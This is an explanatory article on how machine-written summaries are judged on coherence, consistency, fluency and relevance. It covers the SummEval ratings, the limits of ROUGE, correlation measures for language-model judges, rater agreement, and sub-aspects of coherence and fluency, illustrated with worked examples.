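# Judging generated summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and splitting each into sub-aspects

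## What the four qualities mean and where they came from

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to condense a document, the source, into a shorter text that keeps its most important information. Researchers commonly score these summaries on four qualities, or dimensions: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Roughly, a coherent summary is well organised as a whole, a consistent one agrees with its source, a fluent one has well-written sentences, and a relevant one contains the source's important information. The commonly used definitions come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of machine-written news summaries with human ratings on each dimension.

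### Word overlap and its limits

Extractive summarisation systems copy passages from the source, abstractive systems put its content into new sentences, and hybrid systems select passages and then paraphrase them. The distinction matters for scoring because these methods are prone to different errors. Copied sentences rarely misstate a fact, but they can include a "he" or an "it" whose referent was left out of the summary. Newly written sentences can contain any kind of error, including factual ones.

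The standard test for both kinds was to compare the output with a reference summary, meaning a summary of the same source by a human writer. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, automated that comparison. The motive was cost. Scoring by hand at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation that the US standards agency NIST sponsored, would take over 3,000 hours even with only a few questions per summary. ROUGE counts shared words instead. Its basic form works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

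ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that the summary contains, and ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's pairs of adjacent words that it contains. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

Lin gave an example of this weakness. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one two-word sequence with the reference, "the gunman", so both get a ROUGE-2 score of one third, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L scores the first higher, at 0.75, but still gives the second 0.5.

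None of this troubled early users much, because ROUGE ranked systems well. On 100-word summaries of single articles from DUC 2002, systems' average ROUGE scores correlated with human scores for content coverage at up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Problems appeared as systems improved. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) reported that by 2007 the best systems matched human writers on ROUGE, while human assessors still rated the content of every system's summaries significantly below that of the human ones. Part of this gap was an artefact, since the assessors had written some of the human summaries and scored their own work higher (4.87 out of 5 in 2007, against 4.65 for other people's). But part of it was real. Of the 32 systems in 2007, 17 ended their summaries with a broken-off sentence. Those systems averaged 3.24 for grammar against 3.88 for the rest, and 2.46 against 2.79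 for content. Their ROUGE-2 was 0.092 against 0.098, a difference well within chance. The two groups may have differed in other ways too, so truncation need not explain the whole drop in human scores, but ROUGE did not detect whatever the assessors disliked.

Abstractive neural systems then brought a worse problem, factual errors. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, compared 200 abstractive summaries with their sources and found such errors in 60. One article praised a teacher who had tackled a teenage gunman, but the summary said the teacher had opened fire. ROUGE did not check for factual errors, and neither did the human studies that sometimes accompanied it, which asked about relevance and fluency.

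### From five questions to four dimensions

Separate human scores for separate qualities are older than SummEval. At DUC 2005, systems had to answer a complex question in at most 250 words, drawing on 25 to 50 newspaper articles. As Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2005*, describes, NIST's assessors put five linguistic quality questions to each summary:

- Grammaticality: is the text free of formatting debris, capitalisation errors and broken sentences?
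- Non-redundancy: does it avoid repeating sentences, facts or full names where a pronoun would do?
- Referential clarity: can the reader tell who or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to?
- Focus: does every sentence relate to the rest?
- Structure and coherence: do the sentences build on one another?

The assessors answered each on a five-point scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good", without comparing the summary with a reference or with the question it was meant to answer. They scored content separately as "responsiveness", which measured how much of the information in the summary helped to answer the question. NIST reported no combined score.

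Keeping the scores separate revealed differences that an average would have hidden. NIST had entered a trivial baseline that returned the first 250 words of the most recent article. Among the 32 automatic entries, it ranked first on every linguistic question except grammaticality, where it ranked fourth, but it ranked 29th on responsiveness, the content score. The system that ranked first on responsiveness ranked last on grammaticality. The baseline scored significantly higher than that system on all five linguistic questions and significantly lower on responsiveness.

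What the five questions lack is any check on whether a summary is true to its sources. The likely reason is that there was little need for one: most systems in 2005 copied whole sentences and made no attempt to reword them. The gap persisted for longer than that excuse did. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, had raters score informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence, two "semantic" dimensions and two "syntactic" ones, and again left out factual agreement with the source. The set that prevailed appears in Kryściński and colleagues, who credit the rating protocol to a 2018 paper by Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, and who gave each dimension a definition of one phrase. Fabbri and colleagues kept those phrases and added guidance for raters:

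- Coherence is "the collective quality of all sentences". The guidance repeats DUC's structure question: each sentence should lead on to the next until they add up to an organised account of the topic, and a pile of facts on the same subject is not enough.
- Consistency is "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source". Every statement must follow from the source, and raters were to penalise hallucinated facts, those that the system made up. A statement that is true of the world but has no support in the source still fails.
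- Fluency is "the quality of individual sentences". The guidance comes from DUC's grammaticality question.
- Relevance is "selection of important content from the source". Raters were to penalise redundancy and excess information, and the instructions on their screens asked whether the summary held all and only the important aspects, so omissions count as well.

DUC's grammaticality thus became fluency, and its structure question became coherence. DUC 2005 treated non-redundancy as part of readability, but in SummEval a repeated fact lowers the score for content selection. Referential clarity and focus no longer have separate scores, so a rater who finds an unclear "he" has to decide which dimension's score to lower.

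The four qualities also differ in what a rater needs to judge them. Coherence and fluency can be judged from the summary alone. Consistency requires the source, as *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) notes. Relevance does too, because a rater can't tell what a summary left out without knowing what the source contains. A reference summary can replace the source when judging relevance, as ROUGE in effect assumes, but then one writer's choice of content becomes the standard.

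### One source and four faulty summaries

Suppose that the source is this invented news item:

> Harwick council voted on Monday to close the Mill Street bridge on 3 May. Engineers had found cracks in two supports. Repairs should take eight months and cost £4 million. Buses will use Station Road. The bridge opened in 1931 and has green railings.

A sound summary would be: "Harwick council will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 May after engineers found cracks in two supports. Repairs should take eight months and cost £4 million." Each summary in the table below fails on one dimension and is acceptable on the other three. The last column gives its ROUGE-1 score with the sound summary as the reference.

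| Fails on | Summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Repairs should take eight months. The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close on 3 May. They will cost £4 million. Engineers found cracks in two supports. | 0.89 |
| Consistency | Harwick council will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 May after engineers found cracks in two supports. Repairs should take eight weeks and cost £4 million. | 0.96 |
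| Fluency | Harwick council will closes the Mill Street bridge on 3 May after engineers finding cracks in two supports. Repairs should to take eight months and cost £4 million million. | 0.93 |
| Relevance | The Mill Street bridge in Harwick opened in 1931. It has green railings. | 0.22 |

The sentences in the incoherent summary are correct, important and grammatical, but they are not in a logical order, and "They" appears far from the repairs it refers to. The inconsistent summary differs from the sound version by a single word and gets the highest overlap score of the four. Only the irrelevant summary scores badly on ROUGE-1, so this small example supports scoring the four qualities separately.

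Real summaries seldom fail on only one quality. One summary in SummEval, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, ends a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera" and repeats that he dropped his rifle. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, as expected, but also only 3.3 for coherence.

### Ratings, judges and meta-evaluation

Those figures are averages on a Likert scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better. Three experts rated each SummEval summary on each dimension, so an average can take only 13 values, from 1 to 5 in steps of a third.

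Human ratings are slow and expensive, and much of the later work tries to replace the rater with a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score text. The simplest version gives the model the rater's instructions. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), for instance, gave ChatGPT an article, a summary and SummEval's definition of one dimension. One variant of the prompt had ChatGPT choose among five options, A to E, standing for scores from one to five.

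Testing how good such a judge is is called meta-evaluation. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to treat human scores as the gold standard, score the same summaries automatically, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. Three correlation coefficients are common, and all run from 1 (full agreement) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (full reversal).

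Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots one set of scores against the other, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Spearman's rho replaces each score by its rank and then does the same, so only the order matters. Kendall's tau also uses only the order, but counts pairs. Take two summaries at a time. If the metric and the humans prefer the same one, the pair is concordant, and if they prefer different ones it is discordant. Without ties,

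tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Here are four summaries with invented scores:

| Summary | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 |
| D | 2 | 0.20 |

Four summaries make six pairs. The metric ranks B above A, while the humans rank A above B, and they agree on the other five pairs. Tau is therefore (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. For the same scores, Spearman's rho is 0.80 and Pearson's r is 0.85, so comparing figures from two papers means little unless both used the same coefficient.

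Ties need a correction, and judges that score in whole numbers produce many of them. Suppose a judge gives A and B a 4 each, C a 3 and D a 2. Five pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and A and B are tied. Tau-b, the version Gao and colleagues use, takes the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs and divides it by the square root of the product of two counts, the pairs that the humans did not tie (6) and the pairs that the judge did not tie (5). The result is 5 ÷ √30, or 0.91.

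### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) says that people use automatic scores to argue either that one system is better than another or that one summary is better than another summary of the same source. Each use has its own correlation. For the system-level correlation, researchers average each system's scores over all sources and then correlate the averages. For the summary-level correlation, they correlate the scores within each source and then average the correlations.

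The two can come apart completely. In this invented case, human raters and a judge score three systems on two sources:

| System | Source 1: humans | Source 1: judge | Source 2: humans | Source 2: judge | Average: humans | Average: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The averages match, so the system-level tau is 1. Within each source, however, the judge agrees with the humans only that X beats Y and reverses both pairs involving Z. Tau is therefore −0.33 for each source, and the summary-level correlation is also −0.33. This judge would be fine for a leaderboard, but it would be wrong more often than right when choosing between two summaries of the same article.

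These names vary between papers. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the per-source average "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a single correlation over all summaries pooled, while Gao and colleagues call these two "input level" and "global level". When Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic metrics on SummEval under 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient, no two combinations gave the same ranking. Across six datasets, system-level correlations were also the least able to distinguish between metrics.

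At system level, Fabbri and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 agreed with their experts with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 on coherence, 0.41 on relevance, 0.52 on fluency and 0.53 on consistency. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.25 means that the metric orders about five in eight pairs of systems the same way as the experts, compared with four in eight by chance. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so it is odd that it tracks consistency better than relevance, the one dimension it seems suited to. Fabbri and colleagues tentatively suggest that most of the systems copied heavily from their sources, which would make overlap a fair sign of accuracy.

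The level of comparison also explains some of the gap between Lin's 0.99 and later, lower results. Lin correlated system averages. When Kryściński and colleagues correlated ROUGE with ratings of individual summaries from 13 neural systems, Pearson's r lay between 0.01 and 0.08 on all four dimensions. When they compared rankings of the systems instead, Kendall's tau was between 0.25 and 0.31. But even a system-level correlation can overstate a metric's accuracy if it includes pairs of systems that are far apart in quality, which almost any metric will order correctly. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept only pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was then close to 0.

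## The SummEval ratings: how they were collected and what they contain

The expert ratings in these comparisons were made by three people, who judged summaries of 100 news articles. Fabbri and colleagues picked the articles at random from the test set of CNN/DailyMail, then a standard dataset of news stories for training summarisation systems. Each story comes with human-written bullet points, which are joined to form its reference summary. The team collected 44 sets of system summaries from 23 papers, many of which described several versions of a system. People then rated 16 of these sets. The systems that produced those 16 date from 2017 to 2019, so all are older than today's language models.

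### Raters and procedure

Sixteen systems summarized the same 100 articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary, which gives 12,800 annotations of four scores each. The published table of averages also includes a seventeenth system, LEAD-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. This is probably why later papers report different dataset sizes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use 1,600 summaries, while Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, count 1,700.

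The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. They earned an average of 12 dollars an hour. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a senior thesis about it. So "expert" here means someone who knows the research field rather than, say, a newspaper editor.

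Both groups of raters followed the same instructions. A rater read the article, then scored a set of five summaries on all four dimensions. Every set included the reference summary, so that raters had a common point of comparison across sets. (The rating screen lists six summaries, A to F, so the reference may have been in addition to the five.) Each rater saw the sets, and the summaries within them, in a different random order. Raters gave all four scores for a summary on the same screen, so their impression of one quality could easily affect their score for another.

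### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

If two raters often give the same score, that may only mean that one score is very common. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters who hand out labels in that proportion without reading anything will agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

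In the version of alpha for evenly spaced scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same summary. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all the scores, regardless of summary. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

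Here are two invented cases in which two raters score four summaries:

| Case | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores spread out | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| Scores bunched at the top | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | −0.17 |

In both cases the raters agree exactly on two summaries and differ by one point on the other two. In the first case they still clearly agree on which summaries are good and which are bad. In the second, each rater marks down a different summary, so their scores contain no shared information about quality.

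Fabbri and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. They judged both too low and had the experts do a second round, after which the experts' alpha was 0.71. This is still below 0.8, which Haldar and Hockenmaier give as the usual threshold for good agreement.

### Did the second round correct mistakes or manufacture agreement?

In the second round, experts rechecked a summary only if their scores differed by more than two points. If two of the three experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked it. Otherwise, all three did. For example, one expert rechecked a summary with scores of 5, 5 and 2, all three rechecked one with 5, 3 and 1, and nobody had to recheck one with 5, 5 and 3. During the recheck, the experts could see their colleagues' first-round scores.

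Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when raters reach it independently, but an expert who gave a 2 and now sees two 5s can easily end the disagreement by raising the score. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could undermine the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of independent errors to cancel out, and could pull scores towards the first-round average. They respond that they encouraged the experts to remain critical and to discuss contested examples when necessary. This may well have helped, but they report no test of whether it did.

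The procedure still has some merit. A three-point gap on a five-point scale is hard to attribute to taste, particularly on consistency, where an expert who overlooked a false statement has good reason to lower the score after finding it. The experts also continued to disagree more about coherence and relevance than about the other two dimensions. This is only weak evidence that they did not simply converge, because the rule left gaps of two points or less alone. Some disagreement would have remained even if the experts had deferred to one another in every recheck.

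Two later datasets of opinion summaries, which condense customer reviews of a product, copied the second round and made it stricter. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three master's students discussed and re-evaluated all ratings that differed by two points or more. The raters in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) did the same until no gap exceeded one point. Their average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and the largest rise, from 0.61 to 0.84, was on specificity, where they had agreed least. But this rule must raise agreement even if the raters learn nothing from the discussion, because they have to continue until their ratings are within one point of each other.

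*OpinSummEval* (2023) took the opposite view. Its annotators rescored any batch with low agreement and could discuss problems with the guidelines between rounds. "To avoid false agreement", they were not allowed to tell each other which score to give.

A better test would have experts rescore the same summaries without seeing anyone's earlier scores. If most of the outliers still changed, they were slips. SummEval has no such data, and Haldar and Hockenmaier say existing benchmarks in general lack it too. Without it, 0.71 is best read as the agreement among scores that the experts edited together. The editing probably made the average scores more accurate, since it must have removed some slips. But 0.71 is too high as an estimate of how well experts agree when they work alone, and the first-round figure of 0.41 is a better one.

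### Crowd workers and experts

The crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did in their first round, but they agreed little with the experts. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary and found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the two groups. In *HD-EVAL*, a paper on splitting criteria for language-model judges, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed the correlation separately for each dimension and found 0.00 for coherence, −0.01 for consistency, 0.04 for fluency and 0.07 for relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement between the groups with alpha and found at most 0.25, on relevance. That is still very low, but it is higher than correlations this close to zero would suggest, so the two calculations probably differ in some way.

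Three summaries of one article illustrate the gap. The article is about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist, David Meadwell, was filming.

- Summary A is well written and accurate.
- Summary B has a "he" that seems to refer to Meadwell when it should refer to the guard, and it says that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover".
- Summary C is the "camera camera camera" summary quoted earlier, accurate but repetitive.

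| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no serious fault | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| B: unclear pronoun, false statement | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| C: repeated words and facts | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

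The experts' averages run from 1.7 to 5.0 and drop where the summaries have faults, while the crowd's run only from 2.8 to 4.0. On consistency, the crowd rated the summary with a false statement slightly above summary C, which is accurate but repetitive. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the workers mistook the repetition in C for a factual problem. But the workers also gave C their lowest fluency score, so they probably noticed that something was wrong with it and marked it down on everything.

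The full dataset shows the same lack of distinction. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, the spread of the crowd's scores hardly changes from one dimension to the next. The crowd's alpha is also nearly constant, between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four dimensions, while the experts' ranges from 0.40 on relevance to 0.80 on consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers formed an overall impression of a summary and let it influence all four scores, a bias known as the halo effect.

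A halo effect would explain why the crowd workers' four scores resemble each other, but not why they are unrelated to the experts' scores. If the workers' overall impressions were sound, they should at least match the experts' average over the four dimensions. The plots in *HaRiM+* (2022) compare the two groups' averages, which still look unrelated. The workers can't have been scoring at random either, because then their alpha would have been near 0. They must have shared some standard, but none of these papers identifies it.

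SummEval has no independent record of the right scores, so it can't show whether its experts are more accurate than its crowd workers. A test in *LongEval* (2023) does have right answers, because the researchers planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. On a two-way choice, Mechanical Turk workers with a special qualification from the platform were right 62% of the time, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. Agreement, on a chance-corrected scale similar to alpha, was 0.15 among the workers and 0.71 among the freelancers. This was a different task with different people, but it suggests that a good approval record on the platform doesn't guarantee careful reading. Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert scores when they tested automatic metrics, and later studies that use the dataset, including *HaRiM+* and one by Calderon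 and colleagues, do the same.

### How far the experts agree on each dimension

A single alpha for all the ratings hides large differences between the dimensions. Liu and colleagues correlated the scores of each pair of experts:

| Dimension | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 1 and 3 | Experts 2 and 3 | Average Pearson | Average Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
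| Fluency | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The experts agree most on consistency, which makes sense because one expert can point out a false statement to another. On relevance, one expert's scores account for less than a third of the variation in another's (0.54² = 0.29). The third expert also had a somewhat different idea of coherence and relevance from the other two. No expert differs as much from the others on fluency or consistency.

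Fabbri and colleagues attribute the disagreement on coherence and relevance to those dimensions being subjective. That is surely part of the cause, but the definition of relevance may also contribute. It covers missing content, unimportant content and repetition, with no indication of how much each should count. Two experts could therefore notice the same faults in a summary and still give it a 2 and a 4. Because each expert recorded only a single number for relevance, the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from weighing the same faults differently.

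The Pearson and Spearman figures for consistency and fluency differ because most summaries got a 5 on these dimensions and a few got very low scores. Pearson's coefficient depends heavily on those few, and the experts largely agreed about them. Spearman's coefficient uses ranks, so a one-point difference between two nearly perfect summaries affects it much more.

Researchers normally use the average of the three experts' scores, which is more reliable than any one expert's score. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much more reliable it is. If two raters correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of three such raters should correlate at 3r ÷ (1 + 2r). This gives 0.78 for relevance and 0.97 for consistency. Both figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, but the experts had seen each other's scores.

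Pooling the four dimensions also makes the experts' agreement look somewhat higher. Calderon and colleagues treat the dimensions as one set of 6,400 items and find an average correlation between experts of 0.74, with an average gap of half a point. When the correlation is calculated separately for each dimension, the mean is 0.70. Pooling probably raises the correlation because the experts all tend to score consistency and fluency higher than coherence and relevance, and this shared pattern counts as agreement even though it doesn't show that they agree about any particular summary.

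### Scores near the ceiling

Calderon and colleagues also give the share of each score in the expert ratings:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5% | 14% | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| Consistency | 2% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 89% |
| Fluency | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% |
| Relevance | 2% | 5% | 27% | 44% | 22% |

The experts used most of the five-point scale for coherence and relevance. They mostly gave either a 5 or a 2 for consistency, so the scale worked more like a pass-or-fail mark there. A judge that gave every summary a 5 for consistency would match the experts 89% of the time without detecting any errors.

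The bunching carries over to the averages for whole systems. These are some of the 17 systems, along with the reference summaries:

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (abstractive) | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| T5 (abstractive) | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| LEAD-3 (first three sentences) | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BanditSum (extractive) | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
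| GPT-2 (no training on summaries) | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| Improve-abs (abstractive) | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| Reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Twelve of the 17 systems have a consistency average between 4.82 and 4.99. The same twelve range from 3.20 to 4.18 on coherence. Fluency averages are nearly as close together as consistency averages, with 13 systems between 4.74 and 4.94.

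Differences this small mean very little. A system's average rests on 300 scores, three for each of 100 summaries, so the 0.01 gap between BART and T5 on consistency amounts to about three points in total. One expert could produce it by giving one summary a 2 instead of a 5. Yet a rank correlation gives the order of these two systems as much weight as the order of BART and Improve-abs, which are 1.67 points apart. The top twelve systems make up 66 of the 136 possible pairs, so almost half of any system-level Kendall's tau for consistency depends on differences of 0.17 points or less.

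The averages do separate some kinds of system. BanditSum, an extractive system, has the highest consistency score, but its coherence is mediocre because sentences taken from different parts of an article don't always follow from one another. LEAD-3 avoids that problem by copying three consecutive sentences, and scores almost as well as BART on coherence. GPT-2, by contrast, ranks seventh of the 17 systems on coherence and second from last on consistency, so its summaries were often fairly well organised but inaccurate. Improve-abs is last on all four dimensions.

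Surprisingly, the reference summaries scored low, even though overlap metrics treat them as the standard. Fourteen of the 17 systems beat them on consistency, 12 on coherence and 10 on relevance. Fabbri and colleagues examined the annotations and found that the low scores were mostly due to how the dataset was built. Many references contain links and teasers for other stories on the same website. The articles don't support this material, so the experts treated it as hallucination and gave lower scores for consistency and relevance. The references are also separate bullet points joined into a paragraph, which hurts coherence.

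One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with an instruction to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 5.0 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance, while the crowd gave it 4.4 for relevance. Another begins with "the incident" and never explains what the incident was, and the experts gave it 2.0 for coherence. A clean summary of either article would score lower on overlap with the reference because it left these faults out. When Fabbri and colleagues tested automatic metrics, they used ten more reference summaries for each article alongside the original, which reduces the influence of a bad one.

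## Coherence and fluency: links between sentences and faults within them

SummEval defines fluency as the quality of each sentence on its own and coherence as how well the sentences fit together. Shuffling the sentences of a good summary should therefore lower its coherence but leave its fluency unchanged.

Unclear pronouns are harder to classify, because a word like "he" is in one sentence but the reader struggles to connect it to an earlier one. SummEval's experts seem to have counted this as a coherence fault, since they lowered the coherence score substantially for the palace guard summary with the misleading "he" but hardly lowered its fluency score.

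### The parts of each dimension

The table below splits coherence and fluency into nine sub-aspects. The faulty examples are invented and use the earlier news item about the Mill Street bridge.

| Dimension | Sub-aspect | Faulty example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Sentence order | Repairs should take eight months. Engineers found cracks in two supports. The Mill Street bridge will close. | The repairs come before the reader knows what is broken. |
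| Coherence | Logical flow | Engineers found cracks in two supports. Buses will use Station Road. | The step between the two, the closure, is missing. |
| Coherence | Discourse links | The bridge will close on 3 May. However, engineers found cracks in two supports. | "However" signals a contrast, but the cracks are the cause. |
| Coherence | Topic focus | The bridge will close on 3 May. It has green railings. Repairs should take eight months. | The railings interrupt the account of the closure. |
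| Coherence | Clear reference | Councillors met after engineers found cracks. They will close the bridge on 3 May. | "They" could be the councillors or the engineers. |
| Fluency | Grammar | The bridge will closes on 3 May. | The verb form is wrong. |
| Fluency | Completeness | Because engineers found cracks in two supports. | This is a fragment with no main clause. |
| Fluency | Formatting | harwick Council will close the BRIDGE on 3 may . | Capitals and spacing are wrong. |
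| Fluency | Readability | The bridge, two of the supports of which engineers had found to be cracked, will close. | The sentence is grammatical but hard to follow. |

The four parts of fluency follow SummEval's guidance, and *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a checklist method for language-model judges, uses the same four. There is less agreement on how to divide coherence. *CheckEval* divides it into topic maintenance, logical flow and a consistent point of view, but leaves out clear reference, which had a separate question at DUC 2005. For point of view, raters must judge whether the summary's perspective matches the source's, which they can't do from the summary alone.

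A sub-aspect may not affect the scores even if the guidance names it. SummEval's raters were supposed to penalise capitalisation errors, but Steen and Markert (2022) point out in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* that only three of the 17 systems produced any capital letters. LEAD-3 and T5 produced none, yet they had the two highest average fluency scores. The experts presumably treated the missing capitals as a quirk of the data and ignored them.

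Definitions also change when researchers reuse the dataset. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared the fluency instructions that three papers gave to language-model judges on SummEval. One paper used the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another gave no definition, and the third wrote its own. Fluency scores in different papers can therefore cover different faults.

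### Telling ordered text from shuffled text

Human coherence ratings are scarce, but well-ordered text is plentiful, and a program can make a badly ordered version of it for free. The shuffle test uses this:

1. Take a text that a person wrote, such as a newspaper article, and assume that its sentences are in a good order.
2. Shuffle the sentences at random. Researchers often make 20 shuffled versions of each article.
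3. Have a model give the original and a shuffled version a coherence score each.
4. Count how often the original gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

The same pairs can serve as training data. After each pair, the training procedure adjusts the model so that the original scores higher.

Barzilay and Lapata, who introduced the test, paired it with a model called the entity grid. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) describes the grid as having a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (a person or thing in the text). Each cell records whether the entity is the sentence's subject, its object, in some other role, or absent. In "The council will close the bridge. The bridge has cracks," the bridge goes from object to subject, and the council goes from subject to absent. Coherent texts tend to mention important entities in consecutive sentences,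 so some of these transitions are more typical of them than others. Shuffling the sentences changes the transitions, and the model learns to use those changes to distinguish original texts from shuffled ones.

On Wall Street Journal articles, Mohiuddin and colleagues found that the entity grid was 82% accurate and the best neural model they tested was 93% accurate. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, then trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on the task, and it reached 97.8% in less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. But they thought the model had probably learned to recognise signs of shuffling, which is easier than recognising coherence.

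To fix this, Laban and colleagues tested only models that had never trained on shuffled text. A language model such as GPT-2 gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text. They counted the version with the lower probability as the shuffled one. The medium-sized GPT-2 was right on 91.2% of the Wall Street Journal articles, but the small one was right on only 47.2% and the large one on 73.2%, so the method depends heavily on the choice of model.

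They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences while keeping the order within each block. Human accuracy on the newspaper articles was 94% with blocks of five sentences, compared with 97.5% when single sentences were shuffled. GPT-2's average accuracy over news, legal texts and Reddit posts fell from 94.5% to 77.9%, and on the Reddit posts alone it fell to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The model evidently relied on links between neighbouring sentences, most of which survive when whole blocks move, and was much worse at following the plan of a text.

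A model that passes the test may still be poor at judging the output of real systems. Mohiuddin and colleagues tested five models on machine translations of news. They assumed that human translations of the same texts were more coherent, and participants in their study confirmed this. The two models that had scored above 90% on shuffled articles ranked the human translation higher only 43% and 49% of the time. On extractive summaries, the same two models had the lowest agreement with human rankings, at 0.35 and 0.38 on a chance-corrected scale. A neural version of the entity grid, which had scored only 84% on shuffled articles, reached 0.70.

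One likely reason is that shuffling creates only one kind of fault. A shuffled article still contains everything the reader needs, but in the wrong order. A machine-written summary can present events in the right order and still mention a person it never introduced.

### Differences between systems and differences between summaries

Steen and Markert tested a wide range of coherence measures against SummEval's expert ratings and found that the usual way of testing them was misleading. The 17 systems differ widely in average coherence, so any feature that distinguishes the better systems will correlate with the coherence scores, even if it has nothing to do with how sentences connect.

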